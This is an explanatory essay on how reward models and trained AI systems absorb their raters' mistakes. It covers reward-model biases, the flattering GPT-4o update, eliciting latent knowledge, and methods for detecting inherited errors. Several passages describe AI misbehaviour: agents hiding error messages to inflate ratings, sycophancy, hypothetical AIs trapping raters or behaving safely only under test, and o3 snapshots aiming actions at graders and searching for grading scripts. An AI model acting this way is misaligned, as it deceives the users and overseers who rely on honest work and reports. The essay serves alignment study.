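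A reward model can also fail to learn what its raters chose. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an older OpenAssistant reward model before and after training on 160,800 choices about which answer was more helpful or less harmful. The model's agreement with those choices rose from 57% to 74%, but it still scored the rejected answer higher in the other 26% of the pairs it had trained on.

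Many of these may be mistakes by the raters that the model did not copy. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second labeller, and it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. But two models agreeing against a person is weak evidence that the person was wrong, because Goel and colleagues found that models tend to share mistakes.

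*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about pretraining. The researchers had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text, and each model had at least 128,000 of them. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest. Across all ten, models with the same base ranked answers somewhat more similarly, even after the researchers accounted for performance on a standard test, but the effect was small. The models also overvalued common words, which raters have no obvious reason to do.

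The results of Fein and colleagues support the same conclusion. Skywork used the same training process for all three of its models in the table above, but the models favoured a user's wrong answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. The raters' choices can't explain those differences, so the base model and its size probably do. The comparison is approximate because each model was tested only on the questions it could answer on its own.

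*BiasReducer* (2026) also tests reward models on real votes. Its test set comes from 140,000 votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site and includes only pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. A low score on these pairs doesn't prove that a reward model added the error. Raters who mildly prefer longer answers still choose the shorter one much of the time, so a model that had learned their average choice perfectly would get some of these pairs wrong.

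### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some rater errors come from missing information rather than taste. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands while the rater sees only a log of the results. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who know exactly what they value and choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, but have to guess what happened from what they can see. The reward model then learns how good the result looks, which is the average value of everything the rater thinks may have happened.

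Lang and colleagues call the amount by which a result looks better than it is the *overestimation error*, and the amount by which it looks worse the *underestimation error*. Averaged over everything an AI does,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

One AI does the best work, and another does the work that looks best to the raters. Unless they are equally good by both standards, the second has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the first. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. Their proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Deceptive inflation requires only training that rewards whatever creates the false belief, not an intention to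 deceive.

They illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. With invented numbers, a failed installation might be worth −5, or −6 if the agent hides the error, because the fault is then harder to find. A rater who sees an empty log thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (−6) or never tried to install anything (0), and so values the result at −3. Hiding the error therefore looks 2 points better than showing it, but is really 1 point worse. The rater would have to be more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure for showing the error to score higher.

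Overjustification occurs when raters are too suspicious. Suppose the installer normally reports only errors, so the log is empty whether the installation succeeded or was never attempted. The agent can switch on a detailed log, which the rater would rather not read. If success is worth 6 points and reading the detailed log subtracts 1, the quiet installation is better by 1 point. But a rater who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt values it at 3, compared with 5 for the detailed log. The agent learns to produce detailed logs to prove that it did the work.

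Developers could correct for this if they knew what raters would infer from each log. Lang and colleagues built that knowledge into the training for four toy cases in which the standard method had failed. The agent then learned the best behaviour in three of them, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had been ready to hide errors. The agent continued to hide errors because the rater's choices contained no information about how bad that was.

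A rater may also misjudge what the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who assumes that the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, and training on that choice could send a less capable car over the edge. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed what human raters believed about an agent's abilities, and the raters' preferences changed too.

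### What optimisation does to a habit

A reward model's errors matter more once developers search for answers with high scores. The simplest way is to generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

Suppose quality and habit are independent, each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is their sum. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 100 answers scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 above average. Quality and habit contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of that, or about 1.8. Choosing by quality alone would have produced an answer with quality about 2.5 above average.

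The winner is still much better than a typical answer, but it also has an extreme amount of whatever the raters habitually favor. If they favor length, it will be one of the longest answers. Weaker habits do much less damage. A habit whose effect varies half as much as quality accounts for only a fifth of the winner's score, because the shares depend on the square of the standard deviation.

These results assume that the error is normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. An error with *heavier tails* is occasionally enormous. Suppose one answer in 100 has an error of more than 10 standard deviations of quality, one in 10,000 has an error of more than 100, and each further tenfold increase is again 100 times as rare. The winner is then usually the answer with the largest error, and its quality is close to average. The table gives the winner's approximate quality,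 in standard deviations above average.

| Error in the score | Best of 100 answers | Best of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Normal, with the same spread as quality | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.3 | 0.03 |

A wider search keeps finding better answers when the reward model's errors are normally distributed, but it finds worse ones when the errors are heavy-tailed, because the largest error then exceeds the rest by more as the number of answers grows.

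It isn't clear which row describes real reward models. Christian and colleagues found that in all ten of their models, most one-token answers scored low and a few scored far above average. But those scores combine quality and error, so this pattern may only mean that few words are good answers to the question.

Companies also train language models directly on the scores. The usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution, in which the trained model's probability for each answer is proportional to

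original probability × exp(score / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. If quality and habit are again independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, this raises the average of each by 1/β. Half of the improvement in score is still habit, however strong the penalty is.

Removing one habit from the score can strengthen another. If the score is the sum of quality and two habits, all varying equally, the highest-scoring of 100 answers is about 1.4 standard deviations above average on each of the three. If one habit is removed completely, the highest-scoring answer is about 1.8 standard deviations above average on both quality and the remaining habit.

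Lamparth and colleagues found a less favourable result in a real model. They trained a small Llama model on scores from a Skywork reward model, subtracting points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Confidence and accuracy stayed the same when the model was trained without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the change. The simple calculation predicts that quality will rise because it treats habits as independent of quality. In real answers the two are related, since longer answers may contain more information and expressing doubt takes words.

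A standard test would probably have missed this. Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the trained model writes new answers that score higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another habit. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

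### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the updated model praised almost any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

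OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change was an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It added that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which had probably made the problem worse. Memory had also increased flattery in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

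The habits of ChatGPT's users, who served as the raters, were therefore part of the cause of the flattery. But OpenAI added the thumbs signal and set its weight, and its main signal had restrained the tendency to flatter in earlier versions. The company called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training the update without the thumbs data, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the clicks contributed.

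The flattery was an error by OpenAI's own standard, since its published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it. One could argue otherwise because people who click thumbs-up on a flattering answer presumably like it, but the users' complaints suggest that a click after a single answer is a poor measure of what people want from a chatbot over several days.

The checks before the launch had much the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used the model. The results were good, much as a model trained on Kinnebrook's logbook would do well on his held-back entries. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly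 off. Their reports were the closest thing OpenAI had to a gold label, but it released the update because the trial users had liked it.

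## Whether capable models learn to predict the rater

Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Some researchers expect more capable models to learn their raters' mistakes in ways that are much harder to notice, and to act on them. Others expect such models to learn mostly what the raters meant.

The pessimistic case starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the best explanation of people's ratings includes the raters' errors. He made it in point 20 of *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He concludes that an AI that learned to predict ratings perfectly, and then did whatever would earn the highest ones, would kill the raters.

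The premise holds because reproducing a predictable error lowers the training loss. The conclusion needs more support, because a model with limited data or capacity may never find the best predictor of the ratings, and a model that finds it may not use it to choose actions. It also isn't obvious why a rater's mistake should lead to a catastrophe.

### Errors that are small everywhere and errors that are large somewhere

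In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue, Eli Tyre asks the researcher John Wentworth why predictable errors should be so dangerous. If a reward model is slightly wrong in a known direction, Tyre would expect to lose some value where it is wrong, and not much more. Wentworth replies that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests ratings that are nearly right. He thinks that in many situations ratings are very far from what people want. A slightly inaccurate reward model does little harm, but only if it is slightly inaccurate everywhere.

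A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a search picks the option with the highest rating, and every rating is within 0.1 of the true value. At worst, the raters overrate the winner by 0.1 and underrate the best option by 0.1, so the winner is at most 0.2 worse than the best option, however many options the search covers.

Suppose raters score a million options correctly, except that they give one worthless option 20 points too many. The average error is only 0.00002 points. But if no other option is worth 20 points or more, a search for the highest-rated option will pick the worthless one. Someone who checked 1,000 options at random would have a 99.9% chance of missing the error.

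Wentworth allows an exception for options that are terrible by both standards. Large errors about these options matter less, because a search for high ratings would rarely choose them.

He also gives everyday examples of ratings that miss what people want. Queues at a theme park might take up 95% of a visit but only 30% of the memory of it, so a visitor's rating the next day would largely fail to reflect how most of the day felt. A reader of the dialogue suggested asking people the most they would spend to save one child from dying of leukaemia. The reader expects most people to answer that no cost is too high, a rule that would ruin a health service.

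Tyre wasn't convinced that the trouble always comes from unusual cases. At 20, Tyre had tried to read more pages per day and had drifted towards lighter books, which are not unusual. But this example fits Wentworth's distinction quite well. Page count is a reasonable measure for comparing similar books but a very poor one for comparing a thriller with a textbook, and trying to raise it led Tyre to the books it overrated.

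The harm a search does also depends on how common huge errors are compared with huge successes. One commenter on the dialogue noted that unlimited search still finds better and better options if true value has heavier tails than the error. The commenter had proved such results for errors that are independent of true value, but agreed that independence is a very strong assumption. Another commenter thought the assumption would fail where it matters most, because in unfamiliar situations the ratings may have almost nothing to do with what people want.

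The known biases of reward models, such as a preference for lists or for agreement with the user, don't settle whether capable models learn to predict the rater. Researchers found these biases in ordinary answers, where searching for high scores can do only limited damage. An AI that can take many kinds of action has more chances to find a case that raters badly misjudge.

### Knowing what raters want and acting on it

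Tyre next proposes giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics and rainy days with a book, which might leave no important ambiguity about what happiness is. Wentworth agrees that the AI would probably form a concept close to the human one, and thinks it would do so even without labels. But he doubts that training on ratings would make the AI act on that concept.

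His argument assumes an AI that plans, meaning that it searches for actions that achieve a target. The target could be human happiness or high ratings. Both lead to the same behaviour wherever the ratings are right. Where raters make mistakes, an AI that aims for ratings earns more reward than one that aims for happiness, so training favours aiming for ratings. Understanding the raters better doesn't solve this, because an AI can know exactly what they wanted and still earn more by giving them what they will approve.

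A model can give a wrong answer even when its internal activations contain the correct one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their activations usually still contained the correct answer.

Wentworth then describes what an AI that aims for good ratings might do once it has more power, depending on how it represents the rating process. If it represents a person looking at pictures of the world, it might control what the cameras see and neglect everything else. If it represents the actual raters, it might lock them into suits that force their fingers onto the thumbs-up button. If it represents the database that stores the ratings, it might fill the database with thumbs-up entries.

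Tyre objects that developers would test for such behaviour in simulations and penalise it heavily. Wentworth answers that an AI with an accurate model of its training would know about the simulations. It wouldn't trap simulated raters, because the real raters outside would give that a bad rating, but it would trap the real raters, because doing so would earn good ratings. An AI with this one target would therefore behave safely in the test and dangerously afterwards, without any long-term plan to deceive the developers.

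All this holds only if training has made ratings the AI's target. But an AI can learn a concept without adopting it as a target, whether the concept is ratings or happiness. Yudkowsky himself writes elsewhere in MIRI's list that training hard on an exact objective doesn't produce an AI that keeps pursuing that objective in new circumstances. His example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

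Wentworth reads point 20 as a conditional claim about what would happen if an AI pursued ratings with great skill. It leaves open whether training produces such an AI. According to Wentworth, Yudkowsky thinks the AI would more likely pursue something alien to both the raters and their ratings. That outcome is no more reassuring, but on this reading point 20 alone gives little reason to expect an AI to aim for ratings.

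Tyre finds some encouragement in the same history. Evolution gave people a concept of social status and a strong desire for it, and the desire still works in careers and cultures that didn't exist when it evolved. Tyre admits that status may look like evolution's target only because we already know that people came to want it.

The argument about targets concerns an AI that acts, such as a language model trained on a reward model's scores. A reward model only outputs scores, and its developers train it to predict raters' choices. Researchers can ask whether it learned to predict the raters' mistakes without deciding whether it has goals.

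### Motives that training might leave in place

Early in training, an AI doesn't know enough to model its raters in detail. Tyre suggests that it might first learn a simpler motive, such as not hurting people, that fits most of the ratings it has received. It might keep this motive even after it can predict the raters. An AI that understood its situation might protect its existing motives by behaving as the raters wanted during training, though Tyre calls this scenario bizarre.

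The hope requires the AI to generalise, but not too far. It has to learn from low ratings for stabbing and shooting people that violating anyone's body is bad. Otherwise it could harm people in some way that training never covered. But if it generalises further, to the rule that raters punish whatever they disapprove of, it has no motive to avoid harm that the raters can't see.

Wentworth doubts that simple motives would keep much influence. He argues that general intelligence depends mostly on planning with a model of the world, rather than on instincts, which produce fixed behaviour, so an AI's instincts should matter less as it becomes more general. He thinks people kept many instincts because they took over the world almost as soon as they were intelligent enough, whereas developers may continue training an AI well past that level. He concedes that if an AI reaches that level only after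 training, perhaps because somebody finds a better way to prompt it, it could be as much a mix of instincts and planning as people are.

Tyre replied that GPT-4 already seemed fairly general and was probably closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb than to a planner. Neither of them had evidence about how it worked internally.

Their disagreement is partly about how thoroughly training removes a motive, which should depend on the motive. Training weakens a motive only where following it lowers reward. Raters seldom prefer an answer that hurts someone, so a reluctance to hurt people would rarely lower reward and could survive a lot of training. A motive to tell the truth would lower reward whenever a rater preferred a pleasant mistake. Tyre's argument is therefore more convincing for obvious harms than for the subtler faults that raters regularly reward.

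Predicting the rater may also take more work than tracking the quantity itself. Tyre compares this with friendship, where people could constantly calculate whether to betray their friends. This takes effort and others may catch them doing it, so actually caring about their friends works about as well. Tyre expects AIs with far more computing capacity to rely less on such shortcuts, although some problems will always take too much computation to work through in full.

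Whether predicting the rater is easier than judging the work correctly depends on the rater's mistake. A model can learn that raters like long answers far more easily than it can learn to check a proof. But to exploit an engineer's tendency to miss a certain kind of software bug, it has to recognise the bug and also predict that the engineer will miss it. This added difficulty gives some protection against models exploiting intricate errors, but there is almost none against their exploiting simple habits. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, which is compatible with this explanation but doesn't show that difficulty was the reason.

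### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a version of the problem that doesn't depend on what an AI wants. It concerns only whether a network will answer questions truthfully, and it goes as follows:

1. An AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People watch the room through a camera, but many of the AI's possible action sequences are too complicated for them to follow.
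2. One network, the predictor, receives the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions. It predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
3. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos look good. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.
4. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the predictor must somehow represent the fake or the tampering. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"
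5. The developers train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer. For instance, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious.

At least two kinds of reporter could give all the right answers in training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that make up the diamond and checks whether they are in the room. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

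The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. The simulator would fail in exactly the cases where the developers wanted a reporter.

Predictable mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator, just as Kinnebrook's entries favoured the model that copied his delay. If people make no mistakes, the simulator and its alternative have the same loss, and the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one that is.

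"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats mistakes as the easier half of the problem. If something else about training favoured the translator, a few wrong labels wouldn't change the result. If the reporter could learn from 10,000 examples, for instance, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable, because the training set would probably contain no errors. The report also suggests penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong. People may be able to meet these standards on simple questions about a diamond, but their ratings of chatbot answers fall far short.

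Better labels would make it harder for a reporter to fit them by simulating a human observer, but would not rule this out. Someone could deliberately tamper with the vault and then label the result. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and this person exploited the ninth, an observer might overlook it and answer wrongly. A reporter that simulated this observer would then disagree with the label. But a reporter that simulated an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses would fit every label and still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows.

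### Which reporter is simpler

If both reporters fit the labels, training might favour the simpler one. The translator seems simpler at first, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's internal state, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason from what they see.

But the simulator's size depends only on how people reason, while the translator's size also depends on the predictor. As the predictor becomes more detailed, its internal state may become less like human concepts, and the translator may have to grow. For example, a diamond takes longer to describe in terms of atoms or quantum fields than in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to this growth, so a sufficiently elaborate predictor could make the simulator simpler than the translator.

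One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The human observers see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of a few types of object that move or flicker in characteristic ways. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so doubling the number of cells doubles what it must store. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, which takes an amount of storage that grows more slowly with object size, so it is simpler than the translator once the objects are large enough.

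The predictor may also contain a model of people already, because it has to predict scenes with people in them. A reporter that reused this model would already have much of the simulator. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because they think training could favor the simulator without it. The possibility seems especially relevant to language models, which learn in pretraining how people argue, flatter and misjudge. But the same pretraining may shorten the translation, since a model that has learned from human writing may represent many things in roughly human terms. Christiano and colleagues consider that possible, but think it equally possible that some of what such models compute has no short explanation in human terms.

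### Penalties that fail to exclude the simulator

Developers could add a loss penalty that favours the translator for something other than its answers. Christiano and colleagues examine five such penalties and find that, under each one, training could still produce a simulator or something equally bad.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it should favour the translator | How a bad reporter could survive |
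|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only definitions, not a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex than simulating a person |
| Computing time | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be quick enough on the training questions |
| Waiting for the predictor's final results | It can read the facts before the predictor has finished the video | It may be possible to tell early on what people will believe |
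| Working with many different predictors | It depends on the internal details of one predictor, while a simulator needs only a video | A simulator can recognise the intended predictor and give nonsense answers for any other |
| Inconsistent answers in similar cases | A simulator reports visible tampering but not nearly identical hidden tampering | A reporter can learn to give whatever answers pass the consistency checks |

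The penalty on waiting for final results can fail when a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though it may still disappear. A reporter under pressure to answer early could learn to stop as soon as it can predict either what is true or what people will believe. In this case it would answer that the diamond is safe.

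The counterexamples in the table are limited evidence against these penalties. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they rejected a penalty if they could describe one plausible case in which it fails. They didn't estimate how often such cases would occur, and they didn't train any networks. They also describe their objection to the consistency penalty as far from watertight, and they think a clever choice of training questions might make the penalty on computing time work. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a method can succeed even in the worst case.

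### What a proof adds

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem into mathematics. They replace the human with any evaluator, which could be a person or a program, and use the name *evaluation simulator* for an AI that gives whatever answer the evaluator believes to be true. An AI is *robustly capable* if it does as well as possible on the training objective under every change in its circumstances. They prove two main results:

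- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among robustly capable AIs may still produce an evaluation simulator.

A model can learn to predict the rater even when every label is correct. For example, suppose an AI learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right in the training data. It could learn to predict whether code works or what the engineer would conclude about it, and the difference would appear only with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

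The result about learnable mistakes follows mostly from the definition of robust capability, because an AI that gets the highest possible approval from a fallible evaluator in all circumstances has to agree with the evaluator's mistakes. Real models don't reach that optimum. In the experiments with weak supervisors, students rejected many of the wrong answers they had trained on. The theorem therefore describes a limit, and doesn't establish how close a given model will come to it or whether more capable models approach it steadily.

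The result about perfect labels shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. It also covers only training methods that judge an AI by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so their model omits the difficulty of translating between different concepts, which is central to the vault example.

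### Evidence that models reason about graders

Some models reason about who or what will grade their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined two training snapshots from the model line that includes OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the snapshots' written reasoning discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model took such an action without discussing the grader in its reasoning.

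The researchers chose situations where reward-seeking was likely to appear, so these percentages don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Thinking about a grader can also be innocent. A student unsure what an exam question means may reasonably ask what the examiner is looking for, and a model could similarly consider the grader in order to do a task properly. Actions aimed at the grader are more worrying, especially if they improve the grade without improving the work.

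The paper lists searching for hidden grading scripts as another sign of reward-seeking in current models. A model that looks for such a program has learned that scores depend on something other than the task as stated, but it may have learned nothing about how people misjudge answers.

A model can also reason about its grader without writing that reasoning down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites a 2026 finding by Anthropic that this unwritten reasoning became more common during training. When the researchers counteracted the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

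This is the most direct evidence for Wentworth's view, because it means the representation was helping the model earn reward, and training tends to strengthen whatever does that. But the representation might have helped by improving the model's understanding of what the task required, in which case counteracting it would also have lowered the reward. And a model that uses its knowledge of graders during training won't necessarily keep seeking their approval when no grader is present.

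A more decisive experiment would start with several copies of one model and train each with a grader that makes different, known mistakes. The researchers would then test the copies on new questions that the original model could answer correctly. If each copy repeated its own grader's mistakes on those questions, training would have taught it to predict the grader instead of the truth. To test whether capability makes this more likely, the researchers would repeat the experiment with models of different strengths, keeping the graders' mistakes the same.

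## How to detect and correct an inherited error

An experimenter who plants known mistakes in the labels can look for the same mistakes in the trained model. Nobody has a list of the mistakes that real raters and instruments make, and nobody can separate the quantity from the error using the labels alone. Finding an inherited error therefore requires information from outside the dataset, such as the NMR signals that biochemists compared with AlphaFold's predictions, or the mirrored images that exposed the Galaxy Zoo volunteers' preference. Personality tests have no gold labels, so psychologists worked out one of the most general ways to get such information.

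### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test score reflects both the trait a psychologist wants to measure and the method used to measure it. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and checking which scores correlate.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its raters can judge an answer's accuracy separately from its clarity. The raters score both qualities. The company also measures accuracy by the share of claims that a fact-checker confirms, and clarity by how well readers do on a quiz about the answer. The table gives invented correlations for two kinds of rater, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

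| Scores compared | Raters who judge each trait | Raters who record a general impression |
|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy and checked accuracy | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Rated clarity and quiz results | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Rated accuracy and rated clarity | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Rated accuracy and quiz results | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Scores in the middle column agree when they are for the same trait, while those in the last column agree when they come from the same method. A reward model trained on "accuracy" ratings from the raters in the last column would therefore mostly learn the raters' general impression.

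Campbell and Fiske found that real data often resembled the last column. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and the ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. Ratings of a trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. This was partly because the association test was very noisy. But even given how unreliable both measures of courtesy were, they could be expected to correlate at up to about 0.48, and they correlated at only 0.13.

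The same analysis works if each rater is treated as a separate method. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1937 study in which two raters' scores for the same trait generally agreed less than one rater's scores for different traits did.

Comparing methods is useful only if they are really different. A reward model, for example, can't serve as a second method for checking the raters it learned from. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares what language models report about themselves with how they behave. It uses human ratings as its main standard for behaviour, because AI judges may share biases with the models they judge. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a similar design for testing a model's abilities, where the methods are different ways of asking a question, such as paraphrasing or translating it. A score that changes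 a lot with the wording depends partly on the method.

### Comparing models that should agree

If two equally accurate models disagree in a regular pattern, at least one of them has learned something other than the quantity. Žliobaitė demonstrated this with public air-quality data. Two simple models, trained on one period and tested on a later one, estimated the temperature from partly different sets of sensors. They were about equal by the usual standards, with similar errors, similarly reliable confidence estimates, and a similar loss of accuracy as Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs. But the gap between their outputs changed with the true temperature, by a few tenths of a degree. Someone who used one model in a warm city and the other in a cold one would find a difference between the cities that came partly from the models.

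Žliobaitė recommends training several models and, when they are about equally accurate, choosing the kind whose measurements vary least between training runs. Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong, and models trained on the same faulty readings can agree and all be wrong, as with Kinnebrook's delay.

Comparing models can catch a shared label error only if the models were trained on labels from different processes. Pampari and colleagues, for example, compared networks trained on one enzyme's cuts with networks trained on another's.

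### Reading the model's internal state

The models that make mistakes whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt also show how well researchers can recover the right answers from a model's activations. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained eight open language models on 12 sets of binary questions. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained "Alice", but followed a rule that produces plausible mistakes when it contained "Bob". For instance, Bob's rule for addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

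The researchers then trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations at one layer. They trained the probes only on Alice's questions, where the model's output matched the truth. A probe could have learned to read either one, so they tested the probes on Bob's questions to find out which. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best kind recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers.

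They also built a detector that learns what the activations look like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of about 0.95. This kind of detector can show that a model isn't answering as it normally does, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output. Some methods search for a consistent true-or-false pattern without using labels, which would be useful where nobody knows the answers. But two of these methods recovered only 15% and 36% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues applied them to all the questions.

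The set-up was also favourable in an important way, because training each model to answer Alice correctly encouraged it to keep the right answer available. Training only on flawed labels provides no such incentive. Burns and colleagues did find that correct answers were easier to read from a model after it had trained on weak labels, but they used correct labels to train the classifier that read the answers.

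Later tests of probes have had mixed results:

- *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could predict the first digit of a correct sum with over 90% accuracy. It takes this as a sign that models often encode the right result even when they output a wrong one, but cautions that the probes may not be reading a clean representation of the answer.
- *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task often failed on others.
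- *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found better transfer. Probes trained on simple factual statements did better on an exam-style benchmark than probes trained on the benchmark itself.
- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on some early layers were nearly perfect on simple statements but got negated ones backwards, calling true statements false and false ones true. Probes on the middle layers didn't have this problem.

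A probe needs training questions with known answers. If raters supply those answers and make their usual mistakes, the probe can learn the mistakes too. But as Mallen and colleagues point out, a probe can be useful without being more accurate than the raters, as long as it makes different errors.

### Correcting an average with gold labels

Gold labels can show how large an error is as well as that it exists. Suppose a company uses a model to estimate how many of its chatbot's answers are helpful. Over 100,000 answers, the model's average score is 0.70. Experts then check 200 of those answers, chosen at random, and score each as 1 (helpful) or 0. On these 200, the model's average is 0.72 and the experts' is 0.62, so the model is 0.10 too high. The corrected average for the full set is

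0.70 − (0.72 − 0.62) = 0.60

The model's scores suggest that the 200 answers were slightly better than usual. The corrected average adjusts for that, while the experts' average of 0.62 does not. The corrected average can also be more precise. With only 200 answers, the experts' average is uncertain by about 0.07 either way. If the gap between the model's score and the expert's typically varies by 0.3 from one answer to the next, the corrected average is uncertain by about 0.04. If the model were so poor that this gap varied more than the experts' own scores, the corrected average would be less precise than the experts' average.

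The correction fixes the average but not each score. Suppose the model overrates the 50 longest of the 200 answers by 0.40 on average and gets the other 150 right on average. Its overall error is then 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from every score leaves the long answers 0.30 too high on average and makes the rest 0.10 too low. The ranking doesn't change, so a company that always picks the highest-scoring answer would still pick the same one.

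Someone who noticed the effect of length could subtract 0.40 from the long answers only. This requires enough gold labels for each kind of answer. Splitting the 200 labels into 20 groups would leave ten in each, and the estimated error for a group would be uncertain by about 0.19, nearly twice the average error the company set out to correct.

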